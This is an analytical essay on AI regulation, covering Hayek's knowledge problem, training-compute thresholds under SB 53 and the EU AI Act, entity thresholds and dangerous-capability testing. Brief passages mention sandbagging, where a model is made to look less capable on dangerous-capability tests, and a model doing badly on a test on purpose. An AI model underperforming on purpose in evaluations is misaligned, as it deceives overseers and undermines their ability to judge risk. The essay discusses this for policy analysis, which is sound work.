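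AI-assisted attacks illustrate his point. The agencies responsible for hospitals, banks and power stations might each learn of one small break-in without realising that the same model had helped with all three. The best reply is that Hayek's problem also exists inside government. Specialists at a health agency learn things on the job that they can't fully explain to a central reviewer, who may then overrule them without understanding the subject. Vermeule acknowledges this trade-off. It should be less severe for a body that only shares information, like the clearinghouse in the federal order of June 2026, than for one that can block the specialists' decisions.

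AI might also make central authorities better informed. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model how AI affects the balance between central and local decisions. According to Goldfarb's summary in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, very powerful AI in this model lets an organisation's headquarters obtain tacit knowledge that only its local staff used to have, and process much more information. For example, an AI system that watched the hospital's engineer at work might learn to spot suspicious traffic as she does, even if she never explained her method. The model predicts larger firms and less freedom for local managers, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider the early evidence largely consistent with it.

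Boettke and Giguère argue instead, in *Markets and Machines* (2026), that even AI can't close the information gaps that limit economic planning or replace the process of discovery in markets. A complete record of what people know today would not include what they will discover later.

Regulators also have to get data from companies that may not want to share it, whereas a company's headquarters owns the company's records and can tell its staff to use a system that learns from them. AI could help officials read a million incident reports, but only if those reports are filed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests that AI might also help officials predict whether a rule will work. But more data may not change their minds, because they tend to discount evidence against the rules they prefer, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center warns.

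### Who knows what about AI?

Officials might need several kinds of knowledge to regulate AI, and each has different obstacles.

| Kind of knowledge | Who holds it | Can a regulator get it? |
|---|---|---|
| How models work and perform in tests | A few developers | Mostly, if it can compel honest disclosure and has the staff to understand it |
| How people use models | Users, with partial records at developers and other businesses | In part, because the records often lack context |
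| Harm suffered | Victims | Losses fairly easily, but the part that AI played only with difficulty |
| Cost of precautions | Developers and users | Poorly, especially the value of uses that a rule prevents |
| Threats from criminals and foreign states | Intelligence and police agencies, among others | Much of it is already in government, but secrecy makes it hard to share |

Hayek's argument applies least to knowledge of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in development and how their models performed in internal tests, but don't disclose much of this. They sometimes have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure. This knowledge is private more than it is dispersed, so the regulator knows who has it but has to make them share it.

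Governments often gather the knowledge they need to regulate other industries. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives the examples of inspectors who enter drug factories, tax authorities who demand financial records and antitrust officials who subpoena commercial information. In these fields, governments have decided what companies must do, and this determines what officials may ask to see. Governments are still working out whether and how to regulate AI.

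Regulators have a harder time gathering knowledge about models that a developer uses only inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator may need to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish that a law covers it, yet have no power to demand those facts until it has established coverage. New York's disclosure statements help by making large developers identify themselves, which California doesn't require. But neither state gives officials a way to see how a developer normally operates internally, so they would struggle to notice anything unusual.

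Companies may also share misleading information, much as banks try to game financial regulators' stress tests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how governments can stop developers from "sandbagging", or deliberately making a model look less capable in tests of dangerous abilities. It also asks whether companies would tell the government if they found a model was dangerous. Requiring companies to disclose test results is of limited use if nobody can check how they ran the tests.

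Even when companies disclose information honestly, a regulator needs people who can understand it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI companies have over outsiders who want evidence from them. These include the model, its training data, internal documents, usage logs, expertise and specialised tools. A regulator with a copy of the model but no good engineers would learn little. It might hire engineers from the companies it regulates, who would bring some of their tacit knowledge, but it might also come to depend on those companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that regulators who know less than the firms they oversee find it hard not to defer to them.

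Even the developer may not know how its model will behave. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulation assumes that people in a company understand and can control the risks of its activities. That assumption becomes doubtful when they delegate work to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A disclosure rule can't give the regulator knowledge that the developer lacks, but a duty to test can sometimes produce it. This is a reason to regulate early that Hayek's argument doesn't address, because his argument is about knowledge that already exists.

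Knowledge of how people use AI is much closer to the dispersed knowledge Hayek described. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, so it can see more of how its product is used than a tin producer can. But the logs often lack the context needed to judge a request. A request to find weaknesses in a hospital's network could come from the hospital's own security team, a student or an attacker. If the developer reports only the number of "cybersecurity requests" to a regulator, the figure hides these differences, which was Hayek's objection to statistics. If it sends full conversations, it exposes its customers' private affairs. And if people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer may have no logs.

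Victims know best what a cyberattack did to them, and some of this is easy to report. Hospitals can say how long their computers were down and what the repairs cost, and a regulator can add up the figures. Finding the cause is harder. The hospital may not know that the attacker used AI, while the AI developer has a record of the attacker's conversation with the model but doesn't know that an attack followed. Somebody has to combine the two pieces of information, and Vermeule's argument for central coordination is strongest here. The coordinating body will need reports of ordinary attacks as well as catastrophes, and the narrow incident rules in California's law would leave out many of the ordinary ones.

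Developers know roughly what precautions such as building a filter or delaying a release cost them, but they have a reason to exaggerate when they oppose a rule. The burden on users is even harder to discover. A filter might stop a hospital's security team from testing its own network, and the team might test less and never complain. Competition can reveal some of this burden when customers leave an over-cautious developer for a rival. It can also push developers to drop a filter worth having, since the customers who leave don't bear the harm from the attacks it would have prevented. A rule that leaves the choice of method to developers at least lets them use what they know about the cheapest way to prevent harm.

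Intelligence agencies may know that a criminal group is preparing to attack hospitals, or that a foreign government has stolen a model. The central authority knows more about such threats than the developer does, and has to get that knowledge to the people who can act on it. A developer can't learn about a secret plan from prices, the way Hayek thought the man on the spot could learn what he needed. Officials can't publish everything without revealing their sources. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests letting developers run sensitive tests on government computers in secure facilities, or requiring guarantees that they will delete classified data afterwards.

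### Should governments regulate anyway?

Some of Hayek's followers conclude that governments should not try to regulate AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026), by the lawyer Jeffrey Depp, argues that no level of government can do so effectively, because regulators lack the knowledge "to determine what AI should become" and politics would gradually turn limited oversight into extensive control. The title of a related essay by Depp, *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, goes even further. However, the Committee for Justice, where Depp works, says he doesn't want a regulatory vacuum, but wants policymakers to be humbler about what they can know and to leave room for experiments.

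The strong conclusion follows only if regulating AI means deciding what AI should become. A law that told developers which products to build would do that, but a law against helping people attack hospitals would not. The conclusion also requires that the necessary knowledge be impossible to obtain, not just expensive or private. This is plausible for knowledge of the uses that people will invent over the next ten years, but not for a test result that a developer already has on file.

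Markets would also have to control harm to outsiders better than an imperfect regulator could. Depp is right that companies learn by trial and error, but they learn most reliably when they bear the losses from their failures. His argument from uncertainty doesn't show that markets would do better either, because if nobody can foresee the consequences of AI, nobody can be confident that the harm will be small without regulation.

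The political half of his argument doesn't depend on Hayek. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains how a central AI regulator could give lobbyists a single place to obstruct AI. Lawyers or doctors, for example, might demand that a licensed professional check any AI work that competes with theirs. This is a good reason to give a regulator a narrow remit, but it is a reason to have no regulator only if the remit can't stay narrow. The evidence so far is mixed, since California and New York retreated from stricter proposals while the EU gave the Commission broad powers. These laws are too new to test a claim about how regulation grows over decades.

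In *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, Lynne Kiesling and Lee defend the milder conclusion that governments should act but expect to be wrong. They use "epistemic humility" to mean admitting that a regulator's knowledge is partial, fallible and provisional. The GW Regulatory Studies Center used the same phrase to argue for light regulation, but Kiesling and Lee care more about whether agencies can correct their rules than about how much they regulate. They also think unelected officials gain democratic legitimacy by showing they are open to being wrong.

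They list several ways to make a rule easier to correct. With a sunset clause, the cyberattack law would expire after, say, three years unless the legislature renewed it. A pilot programme would try out the mandatory filter on a few developers first. A contingent rule would take effect only under certain conditions, such as AI-assisted attacks passing a set number. A costly opt-out would let a developer pay to avoid a requirement, which probably only those with a good reason would do.

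Kiesling and Lee also see different state laws as a source of knowledge, and give the example of charging stations for electric cars. California divides the work between utilities and private operators, Texas generally bars utilities from owning public chargers, and Florida let utilities build networks but changed course in 2024. Each state can learn from the others' results. Learning from other states will probably work less well for frontier AI, because the state laws bind many of the same companies. If a developer adopts Illinois's audits for all its models, its safety record in California won't show what would have happened without them.

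The milder approach can work only if early mistakes are survivable. A bad rule about charging stations wastes money until somebody changes it, but a weak rule about catastrophic attacks could lead to disaster the first time it fails. It might also appear to work for years because such attacks are rare. Regulators would therefore have to learn from near misses, such as a model breaking into a hospital's network during a test or hospital staff stopping an attack in time.

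Someone must also be willing and able to change the rule. Lee cites a study of three US agencies which found that they often revise their rules informally. But California sets out frontier AI developers' main duties in a statute, which the legislature has to amend. The yearly review by the state's Department of Technology will be much more useful if the department can find out whether models below the compute threshold have caused serious harm.

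## How well does training compute identify the models that need oversight?

A regulator needs very little knowledge to apply a compute threshold, because a few companies already hold the records. But compute measures how much computation went into training a model, while the legislature behind the cyberattack law cares about whether the model can help someone shut down a hospital. A compute threshold is useful only while training compute is closely related to that ability.

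### How to count it

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the six in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. When a model processes a token, it performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

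Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the threshold of 10²⁶ that California and New York use. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold but below the states' threshold.

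The larger model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A more detailed calculation that includes the extra work of processing long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the short formula is only about 6% off. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

A regulator can check the result against the hardware. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so training usually achieves only 20% to 60% of the maximum speed. At 40%, Meta's chips would need about 67 days for 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a developer reported that figure but had run the same chips for a year, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. Across 23 models that allowed both calculations, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is small when the legal thresholds are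 a factor of ten apart, but it could put a model close to a threshold on the wrong side of it.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their defence of compute thresholds on scaling laws, the regular patterns researchers have found between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. More compute generally means better predictions. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, partly because more people use and rely on them. Each step is only a tendency, and the step from capability to harm is probably the weakest, because harm depends on much besides the model. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

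They still prefer training compute as a starting point. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so companies plan it carefully and know in advance roughly how much compute it will take. Compute is also hard to game without weakening the model. A developer might make a model do badly on a particular test while leaving its real abilities intact, but training it on less compute with the same methods will generally produce a worse model.

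Compute thresholds exempt most small developers because reaching them is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10²⁶ about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. A fixed threshold protects small developers less as chips improve, because the compute a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

Because training compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would attach only fairly light duties to it. Under the cyberattack law, a developer above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test whether its model could break into a hospital's network. The safeguards required would depend on the test results. The law could impose a few precautions from the start, such as protection against theft, provided the developer could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless. Other laws use similar filters.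 The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

The argument is much weaker for specialised models. AI tools for biology generally need about a hundred times less training compute than general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of their data. A general threshold would miss them, and one low enough to include them would cover many developers. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler doubted whether compute was the right measure for such tools at all.

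### Why a fixed number changes its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a collection of work by a research group that tracks AI trends, attributes these gains to better algorithms, data and training techniques. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. Because of these gains, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2026, and developers will need less compute to match the 2026 model.

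If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years. The requirement would drop from 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, to 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or in about 1.3 years if it increases sixfold. A new model with the abilities the threshold originally captured would then fall well below it.

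Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress very precisely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three well-known figures. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at about four times a year in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used a new method that puts many tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. Its estimates were higher than those of earlier studies but broadly consistent with them.

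*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. It identifies models that reached a given score with less training compute than any model before them, and measures how quickly that minimum fell.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ |
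|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's eight-month halving | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

The first three figures are less of a consensus than they appear. *The Price of Progress* based its figure on the falling cost of running openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training. Amodei has seen private data, but his figure is still a guess. The MIRI figure is the most relevant to a regulator worried about small developers catching up, but it is also the least reliable. It is a weighted average across levels of ability, and the author chose the weights subjectively. According to the discussion under the essay's copy on LessWrong, the data imply 16 to 26 times a year at some levels. A small model trained on a larger model's answers would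 also look more efficient than it was.

This range matters for California's threshold, which is due for its first review a year after SB 53 took effect. By then, an ability that originally required 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the compute needed fell threefold a year, but only 1.7 × 10²⁴ if it fell sixtyfold.

A compute threshold works better for a law meant to catch the first model with a dangerous capability than for one meant to catch every such model. Developers have so far put their efficiency gains into more ambitious models, and training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The first model able to shut down a hospital chain would therefore probably be above the threshold. A few years later, though, a much smaller company might train an equally dangerous model below it.

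The ability could also spread quickly among users. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Models that run on such hardware have to be small, and training one with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes just 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold can give the government early warning of a dangerous ability, but the government can't use it to track everyone who later acquires that ability.

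### What training compute leaves out

Around the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, also outperformed many frontier models in those fields, and that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. These models do better with more time to think, which uses more inference compute, the computation needed to run a model. Training compute doesn't include this. An attacker who let a model work on a hospital's network for a week might get much further than one who stopped the same model after a minute.

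Reasoning models also changed how developers divide compute between stages of training. Most of it used to go into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler favored leaving later training out of the count, partly because it usually took only about 1% as much compute. Yet they cited estimates that later improvements could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more pre-training would. By 2025, later training took about 20% of the training compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Erben, Negele and colleagues therefore count all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. They admit that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, so a definition written into a statute could soon be out of date.

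Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. A company's newest flagship model therefore need not come from its largest training run, and a regulator who watched only for record-breaking runs could miss it. The estimate is compatible with the scaling laws, which compare models trained by similar methods.

Distillation causes another problem, because it uses the output of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". If the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student 10²⁴, the student may gain much of the teacher's ability while staying below every threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues would count the computation the teacher uses to give the student detailed probabilities for each possible next token. They wouldn't count the computation it uses to generate ordinary text, because other developers could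 reuse that text. But the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Two developers could therefore build similar students and report different totals, depending on what the teacher produced and whose definition they followed.

Combining models raises a similar question about which compute to count. A developer might combine ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one larger model that activates only some of them for each token. Adding up the compute gives 10²⁶ FLOP, but the combined model isn't necessarily much more capable than its parts. Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest counting only the compute of the largest part in this case. They concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, although they saw no evidence that the practice would become common. If a developer instead merges several models' parameters into a single new set,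 they suggest counting the training that the models shared once and adding the compute spent separately on each model.

### How many models will cross the thresholds?

A regulator must also be able to handle all the models that a threshold covers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many there will be. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

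| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% range) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the observed numbers of models all fell within the predicted ranges. This is a weak test, because they built the method using data from the same years. Their database includes only notable models, so the real numbers may be higher. Erben, Negele and colleagues separately projected the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with ranges spanning 25 to 2,007 for dates up to August 2026.

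The number of models a law covers will differ from these numbers. Some models will never reach the European market, and the EU may decide that image generators don't count as general-purpose AI, but companies that modify an existing model might also take on duties. In New York, many of the models will come from the same few developers, and the revenue threshold will exempt others from most duties. The growth is still a serious problem for an office that hired its first full-time employee in September 2026. If most of the models on its list are harmless, its staff will have less time for the one that might take down a hospital network.

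### Can outsiders check the figures?

Anyone can apply the formula to Llama 3.1 because Meta published its size and the amount of training data, but many companies keep these numbers secret. According to Erben, Negele and colleagues, DeepSeek was the only company with a reasoning model by 2025 that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan could not establish whether any of OpenAI's o-series models had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI estimate of algorithmic progress leaves out some proprietary models because nobody had good figures for them. The same obstacle applies to closed models released in 2026 unless their developers disclose enough to support an estimate.

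Compute is easy to verify only with access to the right records. The European Commission can demand a developer's own estimates and compare them with the hardware and energy it used. This would catch careless errors, but a developer determined to cheat could invent consistent figures. Records from cloud companies, which rent out computers, would be better evidence. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, some developers own their chips or are closely tied to the company that owns them, and a developer could split a training run among several suppliers.

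A regulator could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, as Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest. An honest developer with a better algorithm would look suspicious too, so this can only tell the regulator which models to investigate.

### The argument over SB 1047

These weaknesses were already part of the debate when California considered SB 1047 in 2024. Critics objected that the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover far more than frontier models as compute got cheaper. In response, the legislature limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. No research had shown that models above 10²⁶ FLOP were especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and most of the bill's supporters accepted that the number was only a rough way to identify the generation after GPT-4.

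Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He asked whether a law should depend on the cost and amount of computation at all, or whether regulators should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". This objection is stronger against a law that treats every large model as dangerous than against SB 1047, which used compute to decide which developers it covered and then required them to take reasonable care. Even if regulators evaluate actual risks, someone still has to decide which of the thousands of available models to evaluate.

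The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of her point about risk, but reply that she misdescribes existing laws and pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for. A crude measure may be good enough for deciding which developers to ask for test results, even if it would be a bad basis for banning a model.

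Dean Ball made a more economic argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. US law regulates banks differently according to how much capital they hold, and banks generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that AI developers already want to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball's example was a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, so the fraction is uncertain, but the trend toward smaller models that match or outperform older, larger ones is real.

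Ball concluded that lawmakers must either keep raising the threshold or eventually bring much of the AI industry under government oversight. He expected that raising it would limit the law to the largest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. He thought this would achieve little because the largest companies already took safety seriously. That is an argument against regulating frontier developers by any method, and it requires much more trust in them than the rest of his case does.

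One of the best-known replies, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, appeared in the AI newsletter Transformer a month after the veto. It defends a two-stage system in which compute decides which models to test and the results decide which ones to restrict. Without the first stage, it argues, every start-up would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests, mostly for models that nobody expected to be dangerous. Alternatives to compute, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release. The essay also argues that secret training runs are unlikely, because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have to lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

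This answers Newsom well but Ball only partly, because the essay deliberately leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall in the long term, which is the subject of Ball's dilemma. For reasoning models, it suggests also counting other kinds of compute, or covering any model whose abilities are similar to those of models above the threshold. The second option would cover o1-mini, but a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing, which would remove much of the threshold's simplicity.

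### Can lawmakers repair the threshold?

The obvious fix is to update the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models would exceed the higher threshold at the end of 2026, instead of 77. The higher threshold would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download.

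Whoever updates the compute threshold has to decide whether to raise or lower it. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs become more dangerous. But it also lets more small companies train capable models, so a lower threshold would burden many of them and give the regulator more to do. There is a case for raising the threshold if hospitals improve their defences or tests show that the covered models are harmless. The reviewer therefore needs much of the knowledge about risk that a compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. Some of that knowledge may be unavailable, because experiments to measure algorithmic progress at the scale of frontier models are prohibitively expensive. Frequent changes are also hard on developers, since a training run of two to six months might begin under one threshold and end under another.

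A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would rise automatically as training runs grow. The cyberattack law could cover every new model trained with compute within a factor of ten of that run's. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this condition from 2025 to 2028, which would make staffing the regulator much easier, though the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35 models.

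However, a model doesn't become less dangerous to a hospital because somebody else has trained a bigger one. Suppose the law covers models trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. A year later, a rival trains a model with five times as much compute, and the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10²⁶. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be exempt, although it could be at least as good at hacking as one the law covered the year before. Developers would also find it hard to plan around a threshold that depended on how much compute their rivals had secretly used, and the leading company could shift it by choosing when to disclose a large run.

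Lawmakers could instead adjust for algorithmic progress by setting the threshold in effective compute, the amount of compute that the methods of a reference year would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are three times as efficient as those of the reference year, the effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In principle, the threshold would then correspond to the same level of capability even as methods improve.

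A model's effective compute depends on how fast efficiency improves, which nobody can measure well. If efficiency triples annually, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the reference year has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵, just below California's threshold. If efficiency grows sixtyfold annually, the figure is 3.6 × 10²⁸, or 360 times the threshold. A regulator could measure the model's performance instead of assuming an average rate, but it would have to choose a test, and developers could game the test or do badly on purpose. The regulator also wouldn't know the result before training. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute internally, for example to decide when to test a model again, but they advise regulators against using it for now.

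Ball and Ramakrishnan would use an entity threshold, which decides who is covered by measuring the company instead of its models. Their sample statute sets the threshold at $1 billion of spending on AI research and development, in the previous year or planned for the current one. They compare frontier AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, so regulating drugs one by one makes more sense.

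This avoids many of the problems with counting compute. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether to include synthetic data or failed training runs, or when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered developer would report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in its models, and would also report before making decisions likely to produce a large gain in ability or a serious risk. The law would also apply to a hundred small models working together on a cyberattack, even if none of them had taken much compute to train. And because coverage wouldn't depend on finding a dangerous ability, developers would have less reason to avoid looking for one.

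Companies could try to escape regulation by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. It is harder to decide what counts as AI spending at a company that also runs a search engine or sells cloud computing. Their definition covers work intended to produce models with broad, human-like reasoning abilities, which leaves a lot open to legal dispute.

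The more serious weakness is that spending, like compute, can fall without models becoming less dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that an entity threshold may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, although they think the largest developers would still need special oversight. They don't have a very good answer for the smaller ones. Strict controls on who may own or use powerful models would, they say, threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing in the defences of critical infrastructure, which would protect a hospital whether the attacker's model came from a large company or a small one.

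## Can regulators rely on tests of dangerous capability instead?

Regulators can't tell from training compute or company spending whether a particular model could shut down a hospital chain's computers. A capability threshold depends on testing the model itself, for instance on a replica of a hospital network. To use one, someone has to describe the dangerous ability, choose tests for it, get the model to do its best, pick a cut-off, interpret the result and decide which safeguards should follow. Frontier developers already do this under their own safety frameworks, and their published accounts show how much judgement each step takes.

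### Describing the ability

"Good at hacking" is too vague for a statute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, is more specific. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

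This is much clearer, but people could still disagree about how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. The Critical level also describes a different danger from the one the cyberattack law addresses. If a hospital hasn't installed last year's security updates, an attacker using a model far below that level could break in through publicly known flaws. The legislature would have to decide whether it fears the best attack a model can make or the attack most likely to hurt a hospital.

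Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with making known weapons, and CB-2 for help with making new ones. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms and policies, records that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026. CB-2 previously covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model reaches it only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

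A model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing a top specialist might have met the old description but not the new one, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Where a law lets each developer define its own capability thresholds, as California's does, a company can change a threshold by editing a sentence. A legislature could prevent this by writing the definition into the statute, but then only the legislature could correct it.

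### Choosing the tests

Testers can't attack real hospitals to evaluate a model, so they use substitutes. OpenAI used one called ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, as the programmer Willison notes on his blog.

A test is saturated when models score at or near the maximum. A perfect score shows that Astra has at least the ability ExploitBench measures, but not how much more it has, and the test won't be able to distinguish Astra from a stronger successor. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra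 took over the target far more often than Sol did, and it discovered and used two zero-days.

Fresh tests tend to be small because a limited number of serious flaws are found in one summer. If a model solved 10 problems out of 20, its true success rate on problems of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Whether it fell above or below a legal cut-off of 50% would then depend largely on chance.

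The choice of test matters even more. On ExploitGym, another set of hacking tasks, Astra scored only 42.4%, against 30.3% for Sol. A law requiring safeguards for models that score 50% or more would have exempted Astra if it used ExploitGym and covered it if it used the other test. The regulator would need to know which test better resembles an attack on a hospital, and it can't learn that from the scores.

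Saturation has also changed how Anthropic assesses its models. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many concrete tests, so concluding that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the reviewers at MCNAIR found that Anthropic's decision on CB-2 depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and see how much the model helps them. As far as they knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026.

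Red-teaming is closer to real misuse than exam questions are, though its results depend on which experts take part and how long they have. A regulator could rerun an automated test to check a developer's figure, but it would struggle to repeat a month of conversations between a model and a group of virologists.

### Getting the model to do its best

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers set the model up badly, which researchers call under-elicitation. Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that feeds it information, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can affect results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard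 had got past the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, it solved all six levels.

Astra's results at release were even stranger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, in which it carries forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

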